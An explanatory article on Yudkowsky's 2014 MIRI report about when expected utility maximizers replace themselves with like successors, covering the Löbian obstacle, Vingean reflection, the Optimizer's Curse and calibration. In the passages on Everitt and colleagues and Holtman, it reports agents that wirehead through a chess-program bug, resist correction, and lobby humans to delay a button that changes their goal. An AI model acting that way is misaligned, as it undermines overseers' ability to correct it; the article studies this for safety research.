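# Yudkowsky's 2014 report on expected utility maximizers that replace themselves with successors

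## The problem of trusting a successor, and where the report came from

*Distributions Allowing Tiling of Staged Subjective EU Maximizers* is a short technical report by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on mathematical questions about safe artificial intelligence, released it on 6 June 2014. Yudkowsky asks when an agent that can choose its own replacement will choose one that follows the same decision rule.

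The rule here is expected utility (EU) maximization, the standard account of rational choice in economics and decision theory. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. For each available action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products, then takes the action with the largest sum. Suppose an agent estimates that one action has an 80% chance of an outcome worth 10 and otherwise yields 0, while another action yields 7 for certain. The first has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the agent takes it. Another EU maximizer that put the chance at 60% would get 6 and take the certain 7, and both would have followed the rule correctly. "Subjective" in the title means that the agent weighs outcomes by its own probabilities, whatever the true frequencies are. "Staged" means that the choices come one at a time, with a new agent in charge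 at each step.

The work behind the report dates from a workshop held a month earlier. MIRI (2014) had announced in February that its 7th Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection, from 3 to 11 May, would focus on decision theory and "tiling agents". MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists nine participants, all of whom had attended earlier workshops. Four of them (Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Yudkowsky) had been the only participants in the first workshop, in November 2012, which was on a difficulty in mathematical logic that they called the Löbian obstacle.

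According to Yudkowsky's abstract, which appears in full in MIRI's *New report*, the group wanted to find conditions under which they could show that a staged EU maximizer would replace itself with another staged EU maximizer. They analysed one candidate condition and found that under it maximization at each stage "was not actually optimal", because of the Optimizer's Curse (the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate). To avoid this they constructed "an extremely artificial function η" that, in Yudkowsky's cautious wording, "should allow expected utility maximizers to tile". The abstract mentions no theorem, and the group was still looking for the exact necessary and sufficient condition.

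### Self-modification as the choice of a successor

Decision theory can treat self-modification as building a successor. An agent might rewrite its own code at noon, or it might write a new program, start it at noon and switch itself off. In both cases, the agent running in the morning chose the program that runs in the afternoon, so the theory treats them alike. An agent that leaves itself unchanged has chosen an exact copy as its successor. Whether an agent will stay the way it is then becomes an ordinary decision problem, because building a particular successor is one of its possible actions, and the agent already has a rule for ranking actions.

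The model also applies to changes other than deliberate rewriting. An agent changes when it takes in information, because this evening's version will act on beliefs that this morning's version lacked. One can ask whether the earlier version would have approved of the later one, just as one can with a newly written program.

"Tiling" is the name for the case where the answer is yes each time, like a pattern repeating from one floor tile to the next. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines it more exactly. The paper splits an agent into agent-moments, each of which makes a single decision. One agent-moment trusts a later one if, given the opportunity to modify the later one, it does not prefer to. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones with respect to modifications that could violate those properties. "Trust" in this literature has only this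 technical meaning and does not imply feelings or loyalty.

The definition makes trust relative to a list of possible modifications, so a result about one list may fail on a longer one. Whether a property tiles also usually depends on the agent's other properties. For example, an agent might have a safeguard against some harmful action but also a decision rule under which removing the safeguard looks beneficial, in which case it will remove the safeguard at the first opportunity. This is why Demski and colleagues look for arguments about whole agent designs. A bad goal can tile as faithfully as a good one, so a tiling result is useful for safety only if the property that tiles is worth keeping.

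An agent cannot test a successor by checking everything it might do, because there are too many possibilities. A successor that will make 50 yes-or-no observations may face 2⁵⁰ different histories, about a thousand trillion. The more basic problem is that an agent builds a successor largely because the successor will choose better, or know more when it chooses. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) argue in *Vingean Reflection* that an agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it must reason about the successor in abstract terms. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Similarly, a weak chess player who hires a grandmaster to finish a game has good reason to expect a win but cannot predict the next move.

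The principle applies to theories as well as agents. A model in which the parent works out every one of the successor's moves may yield a proof that the successor is acceptable, but it assumes away the problem of trusting a successor whose moves the parent can't predict. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual framework of expected utility maximization violates the principle. In the textbook calculation, an agent values a plan by averaging over its possible outcomes. These include the successor's actions, which the parent can't work out in advance.

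### The agent that acts only on proofs

Formal proof suits abstract reasoning of this kind because a proof can cover infinitely many cases without listing them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) used it as the basis for their agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. As Fallenstein restates their criterion in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, an agent with proof system S takes an action *a* only if it has found a proof in S that *a* → G, meaning that if it takes *a*, the goal G is achieved.

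Nobody expected a realistic AI to work like this. In the post that released the paper, Yudkowsky gave a narrower reason for starting with proofs, which is that errors accumulate. If each self-modification carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, an agent has about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred of them unharmed. Statistical testing leaves some independent chance of disaster at every step. A proof is as strong as its axioms, and if the axioms are true, they stay true however many times the agent relies on them.

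Such an agent might consider building a successor that uses the same proof system and criterion. The difficulty then arises in four steps.

1. The successor will take an action *b* only after finding a proof in S that *b* → G.
2. The parent does not know which *b* that will be. It knows only that a proof in S of "*b* → G" will exist.
3. To conclude that the goal will be achieved, the parent has to pass from "S proves that *b* → G" to "*b* → G". It needs to be able to prove, within S, statements of the form "if S proves φ, then φ".
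4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if S proves "if S proves φ, then φ", then S already proves φ.

Löb's theorem blocks the third step in general, even though anyone who relies on a proof system believes that what it proves is true. The parent can have that assurance about a statement only if it can prove the statement outright. Here that would mean verifying the successor's action itself, which the Vingean principle rules out. Adding the assurance to S for all statements would make S inconsistent. S would prove "if S proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1, and from that it could prove anything.

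A simple workaround is to give the parent a stronger system than the successor's, with an extra axiom stating that the successor's system is reliable. The parent can then approve the successor, but the successor can approve only something weaker still. Each generation loses some of the reasoning power of the one before, so the sequence does not tile. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the whole difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They showed by technical methods that an agent can avoid it, but added that this only partially addressed "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence".

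One commenter under the post doubted that this was a sensible place to begin. The commenter argued that a self-improving AI could equally resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that tunes its own evaluation of positions, and that if there are something like 10¹⁰ candidate models, work on any one of them will probably turn out to be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that a definite formalism lets people say definitely what it cannot do. He compared it with describing a perfect chess player that has infinite computing power. Such a description is far from a working chess computer, he argued, but a person who cannot give it is confused about chess. I don't see how this settles the commenter's question about relevance, and Yudkowsky conceded in the post that the comparison with real self-modifying AI might not hold. But his reply does explain why the next step was to ask where the proof-based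 approach fails.

### From proofs to probabilities

This approach stops working when the agent is uncertain. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their formalism to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows, and offered what they called "a very crude extension" to probabilistic environments and expected utility. They had no basic rule by which a probabilistic agent should judge changes to itself, and left finding one as an open problem. The 2014 report takes up this problem, using agents that maximize expected utility instead of agents that search for proofs.

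Yudkowsky traced the trouble to monotonicity. Logic is monotonic, meaning that a valid proof stays valid however many premises one adds, so a successor with more information can still prove whatever its parent proved. Probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic, because new information can raise or lower a probability. A parent may put 90% on a bridge holding, and its successor, having seen a crack, may put 20% on it, though both are reasoning well. The parent therefore cannot be confident that its successor will reach the same conclusions, which the methods Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had used for proof-based agents required.

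Uncertainty makes the problem easier in one respect. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing, in April 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Take a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Under a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, if the system proves "if my probability for φ is at least 0.9, then φ", then it proves φ. Again let φ be "0 = 1". The system can refute this, so it can show that its probability for "0 ≠ 1" is close to 1. If it also knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1, it can show that its probability for "0 = 1" is below 0.9. The "if" part of the conditional is then provably false, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true. So the system proves the conditional without proving that 0 = 1, which contradicts the probabilistic version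 of the theorem.

A consistent proof-based system of ordinary strength cannot do this. It would have to prove that it never proves "0 = 1", which amounts to proving its own consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out. The probabilistic system only needs to establish that it assigns a low probability to an absurdity.

Armstrong's observation removes a reason why trust between equals had to fail, but it gives no reason why trust should succeed. As Demski and colleagues note, he did not derive a positive tiling result from it. Such a result has to show that a parent, using its own probabilities, would rank an EU-maximizing successor at least as high as the alternatives. A successor's reliability about single statements doesn't establish this, because the successor could still choose by a rule that the parent would rather replace.

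The probabilistic systems were also at an early stage. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) presented a system that could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, but warned that it did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. He wrote that resolving it would require a version that a computer could in principle run, and a walkthrough of a self-modifying agent using that version.

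An agent can also trust its successors too much. In the procrastination paradox, each agent in an endless line can press a button or leave it to a later agent, and all that matters is that one of them eventually presses it. An agent presses only if it gives a probability below 1 to a later agent doing so. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* works through this case for agents that consult a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about the probable behaviour of programs, including programs that consult the device. The oracle can consistently give probability 1, at every point in the line, to the button being pressed later, even though no agent ever presses it. Each agent then relies on its successors, and Löb's theorem does not prevent this.

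## The staged model, and when a maximizer should choose another maximizer

In the abstract MIRI published, Yudkowsky describes the staged model only in words, so the symbols below are a reconstruction. The smallest version has two agents, a parent and a successor. The parent has a utility function U and a probability distribution, and E0 is an average under that distribution. The parent chooses a rule π, which fixes the successor's action for every signal it might see, such as a sensor reading or a test result. The successor then sees a signal s and takes the action π(s), which leads to an outcome with some utility.

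The parent must choose π before the signal arrives, so it ranks rules by the utility it expects from them. The successor's opinion of its own rule does not affect this ranking. In a longer series, each agent acts in the world and chooses the rule for the next agent. The next agent inherits the record of all earlier signals and actions.

A maximizer takes the action with the highest estimated utility, given the signal. The parent could instead build a successor that always plays safe, or one that looks up its responses in a fixed table. The parent should choose a maximizer if it cannot expect more utility from any of these alternatives.

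### A successor with the parent's own probabilities

In the easy case, the successor is the parent plus one piece of information. It has the same utility function, starts from the same probabilities and revises them by conditionalization, the standard rule on which the new probability of a statement is its old probability given the evidence. Its estimate for action a after signal s is then

q(a,s) = E0[U | a,s],

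which is the utility that the parent itself would expect from a if it had seen s. The argument for a maximizing successor has three steps.

1. Whatever the signal, π picks some action, and the estimate for that action cannot exceed the highest estimate. So q(π(s),s) ≤ max over a of q(a,s).
2. An inequality that holds for every signal also holds on average. So E0[q(π(s),s)] ≤ E0[max over a of q(a,s)].
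3. Since q is the parent's own conditional expectation, the left side is what the parent expects from a successor that follows π, and the right side is what it expects from a maximizer. No successor beats a maximizer.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. The world is in a good or a bad state, with equal probability. A risky act has utility 10 in the good state and −8 in the bad one, and a safe act has utility 2 in either. The successor sees a signal that is right 80% of the time. The risky act's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 after a good signal and 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 8 = −4.4 after a bad one. Four rules are possible, and the parent values them as follows.

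| After a good signal | After a bad signal | Value to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| risky | safe | 4.2 |
| safe | safe | 2 |
| risky | risky | 1 |
| safe | risky | −1.2 |

A maximizer follows the rule in the top row, which is worth (6.4 + 2)/2 = 4.2. A parent that had to act without the signal would choose the safe option and get 2, so the signal is worth 2.2 to it.

The inequality is closely related to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false, and that one should make one's act depend on the answer to a question. On their view,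 looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that, as it is in the example, because the maximizer takes the risk after one signal and not after the other.

### Where the argument can break

The successor has to share the parent's utility function, but people's later selves often don't share their earlier preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who wants to save for retirement but prefers to spend each time a chance to save comes up. A small reward that is close can outweigh a larger, later one, even though the same person preferred the larger one when both were far off. If the earlier self could design the later one, it would do better to choose a fixed rule to save than a maximizer of the later self's preferences.

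The third step also needs fairness, the assumption that outcomes depend on what an agent does and not on how it is built or how it reasons. In Demski and colleagues' examples, a world that punishes agents for walking east is fair, because an agent can walk another way, but a world that punishes them for being written in C++ instead of Python is unfair. Suppose an inspector fines every EU maximizer 3 units in the example above. The maximizer is now worth 1.2, less than the successor that always plays safe, so the parent should instead build a lookup table with the maximizer's two responses, which still earns 4.2. Demski and colleagues think every tiling theorem needs some fairness assumption, since an environment could otherwise punish tiling.

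The derivation needs a slightly stronger assumption than fairness in this sense. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, which Demski and colleagues discuss for other purposes, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10. On tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a rule of paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 and a rule of refusing is worth nothing. Yet a maximizer that has seen heads will refuse, because by then paying only loses $10. A parent choosing before the toss therefore prefers a successor that is committed to paying. The problem is fair because the payoffs depend only on behaviour, but the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads, a signal it never received. To exclude such cases, the derivation has to assume that π affects what happens after a signal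 s only through the action π(s), and that π doesn't affect which signal comes.

The result allows ties even when every assumption holds. The lookup table is worth exactly as much as the maximizer it imitates, so the parent might build either. Arbital's *Reflective stability* distinguishes approving of a successor like oneself from building only such successors, and uses satisficers to show the difference. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, so one content with an expected utility of 2 could build either the successor that always plays safe or the maximizer. The maximizing parent would reject the safe successor.

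The derivation shows only how a maximizer ranks other maximizers, and some other kinds of agent would not choose a maximizer as a successor. *Agents that don’t become maximisers* describes an agent that tries to keep its expected utility between 4 and 6. It has options worth 0, 5 and 10, and chance will remove one of them before it chooses. A maximizing successor would get 5, 10 or 10, an average of about 8.3, which is above the agent's range, so the agent would not build one.

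### More than two stages

In a longer series, the value of a successor depends on what its own successors will do, so the argument has to start with the last agent. That agent acts without building a successor, and by the derivation above its predecessor can do no better than make it a maximizer. This determines the value of each possible history when the last agent takes over. The agent before it can treat those values as its utilities, and the same argument applies one step earlier. If h is the history so far and V_k(h) is its value when agent k takes over, then V_n(h) = max over a of E0[U | h,a] for the last agent, and V_k(h) = max over a of E0[V_{k+1}(h,a,s) | h,a] for each earlier one.

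Suppose that in the example agent B can either play safe at once or give up 1 unit to leave the decision to agent C, which will see the signal. If C is a maximizer, waiting is worth 4.2 − 1 = 3.2, so B should wait. If C always plays safe, waiting is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so B should play safe at once. Once C's behaviour is settled, agent A can compare designs for B. If C is a maximizer, a maximizing B is worth 3.2 and a B that always plays safe at once is worth 2.

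An endless series has no last agent to start from, and the procrastination paradox shows how trust can then go wrong. The usual remedy is to count each step's utility γ times as much as the previous step's, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If each step yields at most 1, the total is at most 1/(1 − γ), and the distant future can hardly change it. With γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10, and everything after the first 50 steps can add only about 0.05. In the procrastination paradox, by contrast, pressing the button counts in full no matter when it happens.

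### Everitt and colleagues' three agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analysed an endless series of steps with discounting in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent acts in the world and names the policy that will choose its next action. In a variant, it names its next utility function instead. They let the agent make any modification at any time, which overestimates what a real agent could do. They then compared three ways an agent might value its future.

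A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Its optimal choice is to switch to a function that gives every situation the value 1. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that uses a bug in its text interface to make this switch, after which it has no reason to win at chess.

An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but predicts its later actions as if its current policy would choose them. Because it overlooks how self-modifications would change its later behavior, it assigns them all the same value and may damage itself by accident.

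A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts its later actions from the policy it is about to install. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof goes step by step through time. Suppose an agent that has been acting optimally installs a policy that would choose badly after some observation. In their model every observation has a positive probability, so the bad choice lowers the expected value of installing that policy. The old policy would have been strictly better, which contradicts the assumption that the agent was acting optimally. The theorem covers only situations that the agent can reach, so a later policy may contain absurd instructions for the others.

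Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an optimal agent will not modify itself, assuming it would do so only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption and showed that the agent's modifications are harmless even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. They call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since the realistic value function is defined as expected performance. Their fairness condition, which they call modification independence, is that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utilities depend on which self-modifications it has made.

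The theorem does not cover many actual designs. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review (2018)*, learning agents without a model of the world do not evaluate future scenarios by their current utility function, and agents such as Q-learners do not predict how a modification will change their policy. A learned reward function may also endorse self-modification.

Even where the theorem does apply, Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist correction. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) simulates a related problem. An agent runs a car factory for 25 time-steps. It scores 2 for each petrol car until people press a button, and loses 2 for each one after that. People press the button after the sixth step unless the agent interferes. When the agent was able to lobby them, it diverted part of its production to delaying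 the press, and with enough lobbying power it delayed the press past the end of the run.

### Agents that maximize imperfectly

The theorem also requires exact maximization, which no agent in a complicated world will achieve. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes this requirement by studying ε-optimizers, which may fall short of the best achievable value by up to ε. If such an agent can modify itself, its successors' expected loss at step t can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), a bound that grows exponentially with t until it reaches the maximum possible loss of 1/(1 − γ).

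This happens because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ at the first step, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε now will tolerate a much larger error far ahead. If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, with a maximum total of 10, the agent can lose at most 0.01 at the first step, but the bound rises to about 1 at step 45 and reaches 10 at step 67. Tětek and colleagues constructed a case that comes within a factor of γ of the bound. One small error in the first choice of successor is enough to cause such a loss, whereas in 2013 Yudkowsky worried about independent errors accumulating.

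Flawed knowledge does less harm than flawed maximization. Tětek and colleagues also considered perfect maximizers with a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or too steep a discount rate. These agents lose value too, but the bound on the loss doesn't grow with time. If the utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step, again with γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 at both step 1 and step 67. Each successor is the best by the agent's slightly mistaken standards, so the mistake doesn't grow.

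The importance of the exponential result depends on the purpose of the discounting. The imperfect agent never loses more than ε of discounted utility, but the loss is serious if its designers cared about the distant future and discounted only to keep the computation manageable. The result is also a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not expect every such agent to do this badly. Still, an agent that only nearly maximizes may not tile under the assumptions that ensure an exact maximizer does.

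### A parent that cannot compute its successor's estimates

All of these arguments assume that the parent and the successor have the same probability distribution. The parent does not have to calculate q for any particular signal, because the derivation covers all signals at once. This follows the rule in Arbital's *Vingean reflection* that a theory should mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, such as "for every signal". But the parent does have to know that the successor's estimates equal the parent's own conditional expectations. They do if the successor differs only in having seen s, but they may not if it has thought for longer or has a better model of the world. For example, a chess program with an hour to think may rate a move highly that an earlier version rejected after a second on the same board.

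Such a parent has to treat the successor's estimates as numbers from an outside source and ask when choices should be based on them. They don't have to match the parent's own estimates exactly. In the example, the risky act is better whenever the good state has a probability above 5/9, or about 56%. The parent puts that probability at 80% after a good signal and 20% after a bad one. A successor with figures of 95% and 5% would be overconfident by the parent's estimates, but it would make the same choices and be worth the same 4.2. A successor that put 60% on the good state even after a bad signal would also maximize expected utility by its own estimates, but it would take the risk every time and be worth 1, so the parent should prefer one that always plays safe.

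Philosophers face the same question when they ask when to defer to an expert. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain deference as preferring to decide with the expert's opinions rather than one's own. *Local Trust* gives a case in which this requires less than full agreement. Someone who learns that Alice is 75% confident of rain becomes only 70% confident, yet still does better to let Alice decide whether to take a bet on it. A parent needs a similar condition for its successor. The parent must be able to establish the condition without working out the successor's estimates, and the condition must make choosing the option with the highest estimate the best rule by the parent's own probabilities. The candidate that the 2014 workshop analysed did not meet these requirements.

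## Why choosing the highest estimate can be the wrong rule, and the function η

Yudkowsky's abstract, published by MIRI, defines neither the candidate condition nor the function η that the group built after that condition failed. It does attribute the failure to the Optimizer's Curse, a well-understood result in decision analysis, which is enough to reconstruct how a parent could reject a maximizing successor. The two-option examples here are illustrations, and the workshop's own condition may have looked quite different.

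### The Optimizer's Curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, studied decision makers who rank options by estimated value and choose the highest. They defined an option's true value as the expected utility that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. Real analyses have limited resources, so their estimates contain errors. Smith and Winkler assumed that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that for each option the errors average to zero.

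Suppose three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who takes the top option and believes its estimate will expect 0.85 on average and get 0. The average gap grows with the number of options, to 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out for any number of options. Write vᵢ for the true value of option i and qᵢ for its estimate. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is really best. Then q_k ≥ q_m, because k has the highest estimate, and v_k ≤ v_m, because m is the best option. Subtracting gives

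q_k − v_k ≥ q_m − v_m.

The right side is the error for one fixed option, so it averages zero. The disappointment, on the left side, therefore averages zero or more.

The effect is smaller when the options are further apart. With true values of −1, 0 and 1 and the same errors as before, the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. The 2006 paper gave the average disappointment as 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader, Tim Nieman, pointed out a mistake in their results. They traced the mistake to their simulation.

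Errors that the options share also do less harm. For example, two equally good options might each have an estimate that is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If the errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is right on average.

### When the curse leads to a worse choice

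Disappointment alone gives a parent no reason to reject a maximizing successor. The parent cares about the utility that the successor obtains, and a successor that expects 0.85 and gets 0 has lost nothing if every option was worth 0. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in a post also called *The optimizer's curse*, describes the curse as over-optimism about the chosen option and notes that the decision itself may be perfectly good. Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article about agents that maximize an imperfect measure of value, gives an example. If true values and estimates follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the option with the highest estimate will probably be less extreme than it looked, but taking it is still the best strategy.

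Choosing the highest estimate can lead to a worse action when some estimates are much less reliable than others. The same article describes five actions worth $10 each, with estimation errors that have a standard deviation of $2, and five that lose $20 each, with errors that have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate for the losing actions averages about $96. By a rough calculation, a maximizer picks a losing action about 90% of the time and loses about $17 on average, when it could have gained $10 by ignoring the unreliable estimates.

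Two options are enough to produce this effect. For example, suppose the parent knows that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. Its successor always estimates A at 1, but estimates B at 3 or −3 with equal chance. Its estimates of B average 0, so it is unbiased about both options. If it chooses the option with the higher estimate, half the time it takes B and gets 0, and half the time it takes A and gets 1, so it is worth 0.5 to the parent. A successor that always takes A is worth 1, so the parent should build that one instead.

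The successor would disagree, because by its own estimates, maximizing yields 3 half the time and 1 the other half. That averages 2, which is better than always taking A.

### The Bayesian remedy, and whose prior it uses

Unbiasedness concerns the average estimate given the true value. A decision maker knows the estimates but not the true values, and so needs the average true value given the estimates. For B in the example, that average is 0 whether the estimate is 3 or −3.

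Smith and Winkler recommend choosing the option with the highest expected true value, given all the estimates. To calculate these expected values, the decision maker starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probabilities of different true values before any analysis, adds a model of how large the errors in the estimates tend to be, and applies Bayes' rule. Smith and Winkler call this method "disciplined skepticism".

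The normal distribution gives a simple formula. If the prior has mean 0 and variance τ², the errors have variance σ², and the options are independent of each other, then

expected true value = q × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

With τ = 1, an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1 shrinks to 1.5, and an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 1. The correction reverses their order because the larger estimate is less reliable. If all the errors had the same variance, every estimate would shrink by the same proportion and the order would stay the same.

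Choosing the highest adjusted estimate doesn't bring the problem back, provided that the probabilities are right. The adjusted values already take account of every original estimate, so learning which option came out on top adds no information. This answers a commenter on the blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, which recommends the method. The commenter objected that the adjustment only produces a new batch of estimates, which may have the same problem.

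But having the right probabilities is a demanding requirement, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker would get them. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the guarantee fails if the decision maker's prior differs from the distribution that produces the true values. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Goodhart's Curse* that if the prior contains a large flaw somewhere, a search through very many options will tend to find it.

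A parent judges a successor by the parent's own probabilities. The successor may already have corrected its estimates for the optimizer's curse using its own prior, so that it expects each option to be worth exactly what it estimates. But a parent with a different prior may still expect the successor's highest estimates to be too high, and may prefer not to build it even if it is a flawless Bayesian. This cannot happen in the derivation for shared probabilities, where the successor's estimates are the parent's own conditional expectations.

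### Calibrating each option separately

A parent could ask for more than unbiased estimates. It could require that, on learning the successor's estimate for an option, it would itself expect the option to be worth that much. In symbols, with E0 again an average under the parent's probabilities,

E0[vᵢ | qᵢ] = qᵢ for every option i.

This requirement excludes the successor that estimates a worthless B at 3, but another example shows that the requirement is still too weak. In this example, the successor always estimates A at 1 and estimates B at 2 or 0 with equal chance.

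| Successor's estimates | Value of A to the parent | Value of B to the parent | Maximizer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1, B at 2 | 3 | 2 | B |
| A at 1, B at 0 | −1 | 0 | A |

Both options pass the test. B is always worth its estimate. A's estimate never changes, so the parent learns nothing from it, and A is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. Yet the maximizer gets 2 in one case and −1 in the other, an average of 0.5, which is the lowest of the four possible rules. A successor that always takes A, or always takes B, averages 1. One that takes the option with the lower estimate averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5.

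The estimate of B carries information about A that the successor doesn't use. Suppose A and B are neighbouring oil wells. The successor tests B and leaves its estimate of the untested A unchanged, although a good result at B means there is probably more oil under A too. A commenter under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* warned that individual Bayesian estimates would have "the same problem" because they leave out information that the options share. If the options were unrelated, calibrating each estimate separately would be enough.

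A condition of this kind may be the workshop's candidate, since it looks natural and fails because of the curse. Nothing in the abstract supports or rules out that guess.

### Calibration given all estimates

The parent can close the gap by considering all the estimates together. A successor is calibrated given all estimates if the parent, told every one of them, would expect each option to be worth exactly its estimate:

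E0[vᵢ | q₁, …, qₙ] = qᵢ for every option i.

The oil-well successor fails this test. If the parent learned that the estimates were 1 for A and 2 for B, it would expect A to be worth 3.

If a successor passes, choosing the highest estimate is at least as good as any other way of using its estimates. The proof adapts an argument in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*.

1. Let r be any rule that picks an option on the basis of the estimates. The estimates determine which option r picks, so a parent that knows them expects the picked option to be worth its estimate, q_r.
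2. The parent does not yet know the estimates, so it averages over the possibilities. The rule r is worth E0[q_r] to it.
3. The estimate of the picked option is never above the highest estimate. So E0[q_r] ≤ E0[max over i of qᵢ].
4. A maximizer always picks the option with the highest estimate, so it is worth exactly E0[max over i of qᵢ]. No rule does better.

By the parent's probabilities, such a successor also has no disappointment on average. Like the derivation for shared probabilities, the proof covers every case at once. But the parent still needs a reason to believe that the successor is calibrated, which the proof doesn't provide.

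The proof compares only rules that depend on nothing but the estimates. Suppose that A is worth 1, and that B is worth 2 or −2 with equal chance, depending on a sensor reading. A successor that ignores the sensor estimates A at 1 and B at 0 every time. Its estimates are calibrated given all the estimates, and it chooses A and gets 1. A rule that uses the reading gets (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 on average. A maximizer whose estimates took the reading into account would also get 1.5, so the loss comes from the estimates rather than from maximizing. For the proof to cover rules that use such information, the estimates must be calibrated given everything the successor could act on.

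The condition is harder to meet in a longer series, where the successor must also choose its own successor. Its options then include every program it could write, and the parent needs the estimates for those programs to be calibrated too. Small independent errors that hardly matter among three actions could matter a lot among so many programs. With a million equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate would be about 4.9 too high on average.

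### Why a weaker condition may be enough

Maximization depends only on the order of the estimates, which is why a successor can be overconfident and still make the right choices. For a single choice from a fixed set of options, the parent needs only that the option with the highest estimate is also the one that it would rank first itself if it knew all the estimates. Among rules that work from the estimates, this is exactly the necessary and sufficient condition for maximizing to be best. But it does little more than restate the aim. A useful condition would tell the parent how to recognize such a successor without checking the estimates case by case. (A later tiling theorem by Demski and colleagues relies on an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax.)

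How much weaker the condition can be depends on which options might come up. Suppose a successor estimates every gamble at twice its worth and gets everything else right. It may choose well among gambles, but it will take a gamble worth 1 over a guaranteed 1.5, because it estimates the gamble at 2. If guaranteed payments of every size might be offered, any gap between an estimate and what the parent would expect leads to a mistake for some payment inside the gap. In that case, calibration given all estimates is necessary after all.

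In work on deference to experts, how closely you must agree with an expert similarly depends on which decisions you want it to make for you. Dorst and colleagues note that, according to earlier work, if an expert is certain of its own expertise, wanting it to make every possible decision for you amounts to adopting its opinions exactly. They add that exact agreement isn't necessary when the decisions concern only a limited set of questions. According to *Local Trust*, the requirement is then that if you learn the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, your own estimate should become at least t, and likewise for "at most".

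Alice, the rain forecaster whose 75% should be read as only 70%, meets this requirement. Someone who learns only that her figure is at least 75% should become exactly 75% confident of rain, because her figure may be 100%, in which case she is always right. Suppose a ticket costs $72 and pays $100 if it rains. Alice buys it whenever her figure is 75% or 100%, and gains $3 on average when she does. A person who would otherwise put the chance of rain at 40% and refuse the ticket therefore does better to let her decide.

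A parent that designs its successor has more options than that person, because it can build an agent that acts on 70% when Alice says 75%. This agent refuses the ticket in that case, where buying loses $2 on average, but still buys when Alice says 100%, so the parent should prefer it to Alice. The improved agent also maximizes expected utility, but with different probabilities. Whether the example counts against tiling therefore depends on whether only the decision rule has to stay the same from one agent to the next, or also the way of forming estimates.

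### What Yudkowsky claimed for η

The abstract doesn't describe what η takes as input, what it produces or how it avoids the curse. The word "distributions" in the report's title suggests that η relates to the agents' probability distributions, but this is only an inference. Saying that η makes successors calibrated given all estimates would also be a guess.

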